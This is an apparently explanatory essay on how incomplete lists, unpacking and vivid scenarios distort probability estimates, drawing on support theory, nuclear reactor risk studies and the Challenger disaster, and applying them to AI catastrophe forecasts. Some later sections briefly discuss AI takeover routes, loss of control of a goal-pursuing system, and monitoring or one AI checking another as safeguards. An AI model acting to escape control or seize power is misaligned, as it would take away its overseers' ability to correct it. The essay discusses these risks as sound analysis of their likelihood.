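Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation for results of this kind. In their view, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the combined support:

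P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

Here *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) is the support for B. According to the theory, replacing a general category with a list of named cases, known as unpacking, tends to raise the category's support. The names may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or lead them to give more weight to ones they had already considered. People judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" to be more probable than death from "natural causes", though the two phrases cover the same deaths.

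An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a safety team has a list of ways a chemical plant might fail, with a total support of 10, and a category called "other causes" with a support of 2. The team judges the probability that a failure would come from some other cause to be 2 / (10 + 2), or 17%. A new member then replaces "other causes" with flooding, sabotage and a software error, each with a support of 2. Their combined support is 6, so the judged probability rises to 6 / (10 + 6), or 37.5%, even though the plant has not changed and the team has learned nothing about how often these causes occur.

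The team could also have divided up the causes already on its list. If that raised the support for those causes from 10 to 20, the judged probability of the three new causes would fall to 6 / 26, or 23%. Unpacking either side raises its judged probability and lowers the other's.

The formula also explains why the basketball fans' probabilities for eight teams added up to 240%. If each team has a support of 3 and "one of the others" a support of only 7 (again invented numbers), every team gets 3 / 10, or 30%, and eight answers of 30% make 240%. Tversky and Koehler found that this excess was greater when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. In the car experiment, people judged frequencies out of 100 delayed trips. For a disaster that can happen only once, people have to judge a probability, so the effect may be stronger.

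Later experiments have exposed some faults in the theory. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them will add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Totals below 100% are common when people know little about either possibility. In an earlier study, some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, others judged the reverse, and the two average answers added up to less than 100%.

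The formula also assumes that the support for one hypothesis does not depend on which alternative it is compared with. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* describes an experiment on a simulated bicycle race in which people's estimates of a rider's chances systematically violated this assumption. Support theory still helps explain why a longer description can seem more probable, but it is less reliable for calculating how much more probable it will seem.

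### Why naming more causes is not a neutral cure

If people usually underestimate "all other problems", naming some that they had wrongly ignored improves their estimate. But naming problems can also inflate an estimate that was already high enough. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in salt by explaining why each way that radioactivity could escape is improbable. Some of the audience may leave more worried than before, because they had not realised that so many things could go wrong.

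People's estimates also depend on the number of categories, whatever the categories contain. In the 1978 research, adding detail beneath a branch of the car diagram made little difference to its share, but splitting the branch in two, so that people gave a number for each half, raised the total for the same faults by about 30%.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, explain this with what they call an ignorance prior. They think people start by giving every category on the list an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Each category therefore starts at 25% on a list of four and about 14% on a list of seven. In five studies, answers were biased towards equal shares, both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. They argue that forgetfulness, ambiguous categories and trust in the chart cannot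 fully explain this bias.

The wording of a question can suggest different categories even without a list. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, yes and no. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. In the original experiments of this kind, published in 2003, 49% of answers to questions worded the second way were exactly the equal share (one in seven in this case), compared with 19% for questions worded the first way.

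Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of those studies with 603 Americans after registering their methods in advance. They found the effect again in most of the probability questions, though it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in one question or in a task of choosing between bets. The tendency towards equal shares is therefore probably real, but smaller and less dependable than the first studies suggested.

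A simple model treats each answer as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal split. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* begins from a model of this type. If *n* is the number of categories and *w* is the weight on the equal split, then for one category:

judged probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × (probability based on the person's evidence)

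Giving weight to an equal split across categories can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare event. In an invented example, a person's evidence points to a 2% chance of catastrophe and the equal split has a weight of 0.3. With two categories, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", their estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 16.4%. With ten categories, only one of them catastrophic, it is 4.4%. Listing more types of disaster raises the estimate again. If the person splits the catastrophe into three types, so that three of the twelve categories are catastrophic, their estimates for those three add up to 8.9%.

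This pull cannot be the main reason for the car results. Each shortened diagram had four categories, so an equal share was 25%. A pull towards 25% might have brought "all other problems" down from 47% to 35% or so, but every group with a shortened diagram gave it less than 25%, so they must also have forgotten some of the missing causes. Forgetting and the equal split can also work against each other. Forgetting a very rare cause that is missing from the list barely affects a person's estimates, whereas someone who sees it listed may give it far too high a probability.

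Naming some of the causes of an event can lower its estimated probability. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied whether the named cases were typical of their category. Naming typical cases did not change the judged probability of the whole category, but naming atypical ones reduced it. In related work by some of the same researchers, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause". Presumably asthma and flu led them to think of weak examples instead of heart disease or cancer. The original version of support theory cannot explain this result, because it implies that naming a part should never reduce the support for the whole.

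Extra detail can also make an event seem less likely, because a longer description is harder to take in and people treat that difficulty as a reason to doubt the event. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found this in six studies, especially when people would easily have thought of the details anyway.

An analyst who adds causes to a list therefore can't assume that the new estimate is better than the old one. The same obscure failures might make a disaster seem remote when they appear together in a long list, but likely when each is a separate item with its own probability. A sensible precaution is to ask different people the same question with different lists and compare their answers. If changing only the headings raises the estimate from 4% to 16%, much of that estimate depends on the headings.

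### What expertise protected against

Knowledge of the subject usually reduced these errors but did not remove them. The mechanics had repaired cars for years and must have seen many ignition faults, yet they gave "all other problems" only about half the share it should have had. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo reported the same bias among hospitality managers who judged problems from their own trade, and they attributed it to availability. These professionals knew the relevant facts but failed to bring them to mind when the chart had no heading for them.

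*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* gives a clearer picture than the small samples of mechanics because it compared people with larger differences in knowledge. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still did not allow fully for the omissions. They relied on the causes they had thought of, whereas people who knew little were influenced by how hard it was to think of causes. Asking for a long list of further causes is therefore safer with specialists than with the public.

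Fox and Clemen likewise found that the drift towards equal shares weakened as people knew more about the topic. Skill with probabilities was not enough to prevent it. In their last study, even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing the questions that others answer with probabilities, were susceptible.

Long practice at making the judgement gave no clear protection either. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied 32 men trained to plan searches for missing people. Search planners divide the ground into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each. They also assign a probability to "the rest of the world", everywhere outside the search area. This category is a geographical version of "all other problems".

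The planners read about a deer hunter lost in a forest, saw a search area of 29 square kilometres on a map, and estimated the chances that he was inside and outside it. Half of them then considered five segments within the area, the other half considered five routes by which he could have left, and everyone estimated again. On average, those who had considered the routes raised their estimate of the chance that he was outside from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between these changes was statistically significant.

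The effect was still small, and only 11 of the 32 planners showed it. But the more experienced half, who had planned an average of 48 searches each, were no less prone to it than colleagues who had planned an average of three. Because the hunter was fictional, nobody can say which estimates were better.

Such a small shift could matter in a real search. Hill reports that when searchers fail to find someone in reasonable time, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and the planners did not widen the search soon enough. Planners use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities each time a search finds nothing. Suppose a search of the whole area has a 70% chance of finding a person who is there. If the team began with a 14% chance that the hunter was outside, an unsuccessful search raises it to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.3), or 35%. A team that began at 22% would be at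 48%, and would have almost as much reason to look outside the area as to search it again.

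## The view that missing causes make people too calm

Many people who worry about AI believe that incomplete evidence usually makes a technology look safer than it is. People have no examples to study of a disaster that has never happened, and they easily mistake that lack for a sign of safety. The argument is older than the concern about AI, and much of the evidence for it comes from floods, nuclear reactors and the space shuttle.

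### Floods that nobody remembers

Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, draws on research into flood plains. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates called the people living there "very much prisoners of their experience". Like the societies Kahneman described, they seemed to prepare for nothing worse than the floods they remembered.

Protection against small floods can increase the average loss from flooding. In 1978 Ian Burton and his colleagues reported that dams and levees made floods rarer, but that people then took fewer precautions, and each flood did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Suppose a town suffers a $1 million flood every ten years, an average of $100,000 a year. A dam reduces this to one flood a century, and for decades the residents see only an improvement. Meanwhile people build on the low ground, and the next flood costs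 $20 million. The average loss has doubled to $200,000 a year.

Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction for the same reason, since nobody has ever experienced it. He is right to say "may", because some of his other evidence suggests the opposite. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, people greatly overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. A follow-up found that their errors closely matched how much two newspapers reported each kind of death. People evidently do not ignore dangers just because they are rare. The argument works best for a danger that has never been in the news. AI no longer fits that description very well, and Yudkowsky himself complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries.

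When people know little about a technology, they may also judge it by a general feeling of liking or dislike. In an experiment by Melissa Finucane and her colleagues, telling people that a technology had large benefits made them think its risks were smaller, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. He once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and it caused him "not the least anxiety". After he studied the subject in detail, he expected much the same benefits, but AI had become one of his main worries. His change of mind is weak evidence that the danger is real, because spelling out how something could fail tends to make failure seem more likely, whether or not it is.

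The people who build AI systems may have additional reasons to feel safe. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an "illusion of control", in which people expect more success than the objective odds justify. People also tend to like almost anything more after repeated exposure to it, a finding supported by a 1989 review of 208 experiments. A team that has spent a year with a system could therefore come to trust it merely because it is familiar. Software teams are also prone to persisting with a failing approach because they have already invested so much in it, and people in general tend to think they are less likely than their peers to suffer misfortunes such as cancer and divorce.

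These biases differ from "what you see is all there is" because they could distort the judgement even of someone who had all the evidence. They could still discourage developers from looking for evidence they have missed. But none of this research tested forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Developers' familiarity with their systems also gives them knowledge that outsiders lack.

### The Reactor Safety Study

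In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began the first major attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. No American commercial plant had ever released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so the team had no such accidents to count. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a safety expert at the agency, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

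Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work, which took three years and cost about $4 million. His team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and splits at each safety system depending on whether that system works or fails. The fault trees supply the probability that each system fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that accident, and adding the results for all the paths that end with melted fuel gives the chance of a core melt.

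The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put that chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. For the 100 reactors the agency expected to be running by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Most such accidents would harm nobody outside the plant. The estimated chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people or more was one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many.

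The study's summary conceded that nobody could prove the team had included every accident, but said a significant omission was unlikely. The team had screened thousands of possible sequences. It had also worked backwards from the fact that a large release of radioactivity could occur only if the fuel melted, and engineers understood what could make fuel melt. Working backwards is one of the better answers to an incomplete list, because anyone who knows that every route to a disaster passes through the same point can study that point without naming every route.

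After criticism of the study, the regulator appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but found serious faults in how the team had used it. They doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the team had claimed. They also thought the team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 when they fail independently, but can approach 1 in 100 when the same flood would stop both.

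The reviewers sensibly dismissed the complaint that no list of accidents can include everything, and asked instead whether the study had missed anything large enough to double the total risk. Nobody had found such an omission in the three years since publication, but some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned whether any calculation could show that the combined risk from known and unknown accidents was far below the limit set by experience. Reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 400 per reactor-year, 50 times the study's figure, the chance of no melt in 400 reactor-years would have been 37%. Confidence that the risk was lower than that therefore depended on the calculation, and so on its list of accidents.

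The reviewers also found omissions that made the study too pessimistic. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables that served several safety systems. The operators improvised a way to keep the fuel covered with water. The study gave no credit for such improvisation because the team did not know how to quantify it. The study also raised the probability of some types of release by an arbitrary procedure, which Lewis and colleagues called "plain wrong". They remarked that the same procedure would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

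The reviewers could not say whether the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its margin of error. Yudkowsky points to a possible reason. The study asked experts for a best estimate first and then for upper and lower limits. People who do this tend to start from their first number and stop adjusting too soon, which makes the range too narrow. An industry analysis, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, also concluded that the range was too narrow, but that the estimate itself was probably 12 times too high.

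### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to Congress that the agency no longer considered the study's overall estimate reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, on March 28, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

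The industry had regarded a core melt as "utterly improbable", according to IChemE's *Three Mile Island incident summary*, but the Reactor Safety Study had not. A 1 in 200 chance each year adds up to about 14% over 30 years. The study had also concluded that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human errors were important contributors to the risk, and the accident involved all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this finding. Three Mile Island is therefore a poor example of a cause that nobody listed, because people had the list and paid little attention to its less dramatic entries.

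The accident was still evidence that the risk was higher than the study's central estimate. If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one core melt was 2.5% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 and 22% at a rate of 1 in 2,000. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should then have been about 90% confident in the higher one.

After the fuel melted at Three Mile Island, the consequences were less severe than in the study's general account of a core melt. According to the study, the molten fuel would eventually burn through the concrete floor and the containment building would fail. Instead, the steel reactor vessel held the fuel, the building stayed intact, and nobody died in the accident. The reviewers had criticised the study for ignoring people's ability to adapt in an emergency. Leaving out what operators might do could have made the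 estimate too high or too low, since improvisation by operators had prevented a disaster at Browns Ferry, while operators' decisions at Three Mile Island turned a stuck valve into a disaster.

### The O-ring damage that NASA's model excluded

The decision to launch Challenger followed several months in which managers found reasons to set aside bad news about the booster joints. Each joint had a primary O-ring and a secondary one as backup. In June 1985 engineers found that hot gas had burned through the primary ring in the nozzle joint of a recently flown booster and damaged the secondary ring. Their model put the maximum erosion of a primary ring at 0.090 inches, but this one had lost 0.171 inches. That maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed, and this one never had.

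Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which required managers to address the problem before each later flight. He then waived the constraint every time. He and his colleagues had found what seemed a good explanation. The leak test before the flight had used too little pressure, so putty in the joint could hide a ring's failure to seal. They doubled the test pressure for later flights and continued to trust the rest of their analysis.

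Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, asked Mulloy about this reasoning. The managers had relied on a similar calculation for the field joints, which connected the booster's segments, and one of these joints failed on Challenger. Ride suggested that the failed prediction for the nozzle should have made the managers doubt the field-joint calculation too.

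Some engineers at Thiokol did become alarmed. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

On the night before the launch, Thiokol first advised against flying below 53 degrees, then reversed its advice over its engineers' objections. The launch pad was at 36 degrees the next morning, according to the spaceflight writer Teitel. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's original advice or the engineers' continued opposition.

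Leaving out the undamaged flights therefore misled people who were already inclined to launch. If temperature had made no difference, there was only about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with O-ring damage. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody had chosen in advance to look at the coldest four, but the full record would still have been a strong reason to wait.

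The Challenger disaster supports the view that missing information makes people too calm. NASA and Thiokol both wanted to keep flying. A warning had to pass through several layers of managers who had reasons to resolve it or play it down, while good news met no such resistance. But in the Reactor Safety Study, an arbitrary procedure that made reactors look more dangerous stayed in the final report, perhaps because critics were watching mainly for the opposite mistake. Knowing who gathered the evidence, and which kind of error would have embarrassed them, helps predict whether an omission will make a risk look smaller or larger.

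### Many routes to an AI catastrophe

People worried about AI argue that it could cause a catastrophe in many ways. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues its own goals, a small group might use AI to design a pathogen, or an automated attack might disable the power grid during a war. Each scenario might be improbable, but only one has to happen. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about human extinction, which could result from any known danger or from one that nobody has foreseen.

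People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. With seven independent events that each have a 10% chance, the probability of at least one is 52%. Yudkowsky adds that a list of alternatives makes a dull prophecy, and he quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes's observation that lawyers avoid arguing that "either this or that or the other" could have happened. An observer who warns only that something will go wrong sounds vague. If the observer instead describes a single scenario in detail, listeners may find a flaw in it and dismiss the whole danger.

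The arithmetic is simple if the routes are independent. If there are *n* routes and each has probability *p*, then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% probability, the probability of at least one occurring is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Ruling out one route reduces the total only to 8.6%. Refuting a particular story about a rogue AI system therefore does little to refute the general claim, if the other nine estimates are sound.

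A more general objection can lower the total probability much further. Suppose some safeguard, such as close monitoring of every powerful system, would stop nine in ten attempts by any route. Each probability falls to 0.1%, and the total falls to about 1%. Unworried observers often argue this way. They may say that AI will improve gradually enough for people to correct mistakes, or that any system would need human cooperation to do great damage in the physical world. If such an argument is right, it applies even to routes that nobody has listed, as the reactor team's knowledge of melting fuel did. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether all the routes share a step that people can guard. Worried observers doubt it, partly because the routes they describe have so little in common.

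Attackers make an incomplete list of weak points more dangerous. If a system has ten weak points and its defenders have protected nine, a random fault equally likely to strike any of them gets through one time in ten, but an attacker who can try them all gets through every time. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who criticised the US government for guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism instead of paying for emergency services that could respond to any disaster. However, attackers may not know about the tenth weak point either, a failed attempt can expose the attackers, and an attack big enough to threaten civilisation probably has to succeed at several difficult stages.

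Reassurances can fail in the same way as alarming scenarios. Yudkowsky warns against arguments that a technology is safe "because of A, B, C, D, and E" when any one failure could be fatal. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, all five are true only 77% of the time. But some reassurances describe safeguards that back one another up, so a disaster requires all five to fail. If each has the same independent 5% chance of failure, the probability of disaster is about 1 in 3 million. Someone who hears five reasons for calm needs to know whether safety requires all of them to hold or only one.

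### Correlated routes and guessed probabilities

The 9.6% figure depends on the ten routes being independent, which they probably are not. Weak regulation or rushed competition between companies could make nearly all of them more likely at once. The chance of a catastrophe could be as low as 1%, if the ten routes always occurred together, or as high as 10%, if no two of them could occur together.

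The true figure might well lie between these. Suppose catastrophe is possible only if safety efforts fail badly, which has a 10% chance of happening, and that each of the ten routes then has an independent 10% chance of causing it. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5%. If there is instead a 2% chance of a much worse failure, in which each route has a 50% chance, the total is about 2%.

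Correlation sometimes makes things safer, but it can also cause safeguards to fail together, which was the concern about common-cause failures in reactors. A company might use one AI system to check another and count this as extra protection. If both have the same blind spot, the check adds very little. An analyst who treats everything as independent may overestimate the risk from having many routes to catastrophe and underestimate the risk of losing several protections at once.

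A more serious weakness is that the 1% figures are usually guesses. If the true figure for each of ten independent routes is 0.1%, the total is 1%, but if it is 3%, the total is 26%. If the same person made all ten guesses with the same bias, combining them does not cancel out the errors. People may also say "1%" just to mean that something is unlikely but they can't rule it out, and a number chosen that way could easily be ten or a hundred times too high.

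The number of routes is just as arbitrary. If ten scenarios each get a probability of 1%, the total is 9.6%. Splitting each scenario into two versions and giving each version 1% raises the total to 18.2%, though the danger is the same. Each version should get a smaller probability than the original scenario, but experiments with fault trees suggest that people don't reduce their estimates enough. If there are many routes, refuting one scenario is not enough to dismiss the danger, but showing that the total is 10% would require evidence for the individual probabilities.

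### Whether famous accidents are a fair sample

Three Mile Island and Challenger are well known because they ended badly. Anyone who studies only famous accidents will find that people overlooked or discounted a cause, since that is nearly always part of how an accident happens. There are no equally famous investigations of launches that went ahead despite an engineer's warning and returned safely. Using disasters alone to show that people are too calm repeats the mistake the Challenger managers made when they considered only the flights with O-ring damage and left out the flights without it.

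The comparison also depends on when one stops counting. In the spring of 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Reactor Safety Study's estimate looked much too low. American plants have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is still their only core melt of that kind. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 5,000 reactor-years was about 22%, so the longer record is compatible with the estimate. It does not confirm the estimate, however, because the accident led regulators to improve operator training, plant design and emergency planning, and later reactors may have been safer than the ones the team studied.

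Hindsight bias is also hard to remove. Yudkowsky describes a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, based on a real legal case about a city that did not hire someone to watch a drawbridge. Of the people told only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made no difference. The same bias may have influenced the official verdict on Challenger, which the NASA history *Power to Explore* summarises as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident".

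Documents written before the accidents partly answer this objection. Ebeling wrote his plea for help months before the launch, and Lewis and colleagues criticised the regulator's priorities before anything went wrong at Three Mile Island. But investigators looked for Ebeling's report because Challenger had exploded, and there may have been equally urgent warnings about parts that never failed. The reactor review is better evidence, because Lewis and colleagues examined a published study on its merits, with no disaster to explain. They also refused, more clearly than any other source, to say whether the overall estimate was too high or too low.

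That refusal is a problem for the view that omissions mainly hide danger. Someone who lists every cause of a disaster they can think of may also leave out many things that would prevent it, such as an alert operator or a flaw in an attacker's plan. These are easy to miss because successful prevention attracts little notice. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls prevention "a silent and thankless activity" and complains that history books leave it out. Taleb worries that society underinvests in prevention, but his observation also implies that the world may contain more protection than history books record.

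A protection that nobody has noticed can disappear unnoticed. If a plant has avoided accidents because one experienced operator knows which gauge to distrust, its clean record is little evidence that it will be safe in the year after she retires. Some observers worry that AI could remove many such protections at once by replacing the people who provide them. Others are not worried because they expect people to notice the loss when small failures occur and to restore the protection before a large one.

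## The view that vivid stories make people too alarmed

Those who consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely agree that people overlook important facts, but they think most of those facts are obstacles to catastrophe. A story about a disaster has to explain how it happens, so the audience hears about every step that succeeds. The storyteller has no reason to mention a supplier who questions an odd order, a power station that opens three years late or a software bug that ruins the plan. Any of these would prevent the disaster, and there are far too many to list. Someone who judges the danger from the story alone sees one detailed route to catastrophe and very few of the ways it could fail.

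Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist who helped to write the International AI Safety Report, made a version of this argument in January 2026. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he said many people had begun to expect advanced AI later as they realised "how jagged AI performance is", meaning that systems do very well at some tasks and badly at others. He thought a rapid takeover would also require practical skills for dealing with a complicated world, and that the world's inertia would slow any such change.

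Guive Assadi proposes a different kind of obstacle, which Daniel Filan summarised in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with the forecaster Eli Lifland. Assadi argues that if there are many AIs with different aims, they will have to trade with one another and will want secure property rights. An AI that killed people and took their possessions would set a dangerous precedent, because a more capable AI might later do the same to it. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so AIs may not always expect a more capable one to come along. A reader who has never heard Assadi's argument cannot give it any weight, whether it is right or wrong.

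### Judging 41 causes of death

Research on familiar dangers supports part of this view. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge how common 41 causes of death were. Some participants learned that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated annual deaths from the other 40 causes. Others saw the causes in pairs and said which killed more people, and how many times more.

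People usually knew which causes of death were among the most and least common, but they badly misjudged how many people some of them killed. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many, and they greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism.

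Vividness need not explain people's tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, since people who are unsure of a number often guess somewhere in the middle. A separate bias that Lichtenstein and colleagues identified is better evidence that vividness matters. Even when the true tolls were similar, people tended to overestimate dramatic deaths and underestimate quiet ones that happen to one person at a time. Instructions to avoid these biases did not help.

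Vivid examples also seem to have made people overconfident. In a follow-up that Slovic and colleagues describe, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide killed more Americans than suicide, although suicide killed more.

In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic looked for a source of these errors in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, examining alternate months over a year. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet the papers carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause had a correlation of about 0.70 with people's estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match. After Combs and Slovic allowed for how common each cause really was, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85. When two causes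 killed equally often, people usually thought the one with more coverage was more common.

Newspapers may have shaped these beliefs, but editors may also have printed what readers already cared about. Whatever the cause, the pattern has lasted. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, describe a recent study by Calvin Isch and others in which homicide and terrorism still received more coverage than chronic diseases, which account for 70% of American deaths.

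Publicity can also increase fear of something that has not killed anyone. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine genes from different organisms warned the public that their laboratories might create a dangerous microbe. According to a 1978 account that Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and leading researchers soon regretted raising them.

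AI catastrophe is at least as dramatic as a tornado, so these findings give some reason to expect publicity to raise people's estimates of its likelihood. But the findings can't show that those estimates are too high, because there are no public health statistics on AI catastrophe to compare them with.

### When a longer story seems more likely

Adding details to a story can only make it less probable. For any two events A and B,

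P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its own parts.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this with forecasts for the following year. One group judged the probability of an outcome alone, and another judged the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The participants were 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The table gives the average answers (geometric means).

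| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

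The forecasters thought an invasion followed by a diplomatic break was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. An invasion would be a very good reason to suspend relations, and Tversky and Kahneman think this link raised the estimate. People found it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events were.

As with the car diagrams, the answers were inconsistent, but the inconsistency does not show which answer was wrong. The forecasters who saw the longer version may have estimated too high because it made a good story, or those who saw the shorter version may have estimated too low because an invasion of Poland never occurred to them. None of the three outcomes happened in 1983, but that is weak evidence about the accuracy of estimates this small. Unworried observers can therefore cite the experiment as evidence that details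 make people overestimate a risk, and worried observers can cite it as evidence that people underestimate a danger until someone explains how it could happen.

People worried about technological catastrophe have long known about this problem. In his blog post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was possible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate a probability. Scenarios encourage the conjunction fallacy. They also make an outcome that comes about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. An AI's attempt to seize power could fail in many ways that no story would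 include, and so could a developer's plan to keep an AI under control.

Rewording the question helped many people avoid the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage had suffered one and were also over 55. 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. A reader of an AI scenario could likewise imagine 1,000 possible futures and ask how many contain any catastrophe, and then how many contain the one described. This would help keep the second number from exceeding the first, but the reader would still have to estimate both.

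### How spelling out scenarios affected experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years. He placed the experts on a scale between "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories. Foxes were generally more accurate, but when he asked experts to consider detailed scenarios, the foxes became more confused than the hedgehogs.

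In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise about whether Canada would break up, conducted around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then divided the question into many scenarios combining different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. The probabilities for these scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

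Scaling the answers back to 100% does not necessarily correct the error. Suppose an expert begins with a 20% chance that Canada will break up. She then considers six ways this could happen and gives each a 10% chance, while her scenarios in which Canada survives add up to 98%, for a total of 158%. After she scales everything down, the chance of a break-up is 60 / 158, or 38%, almost twice her original estimate. In Tetlock's exercise, the foxes' adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than those of the hedgehogs.

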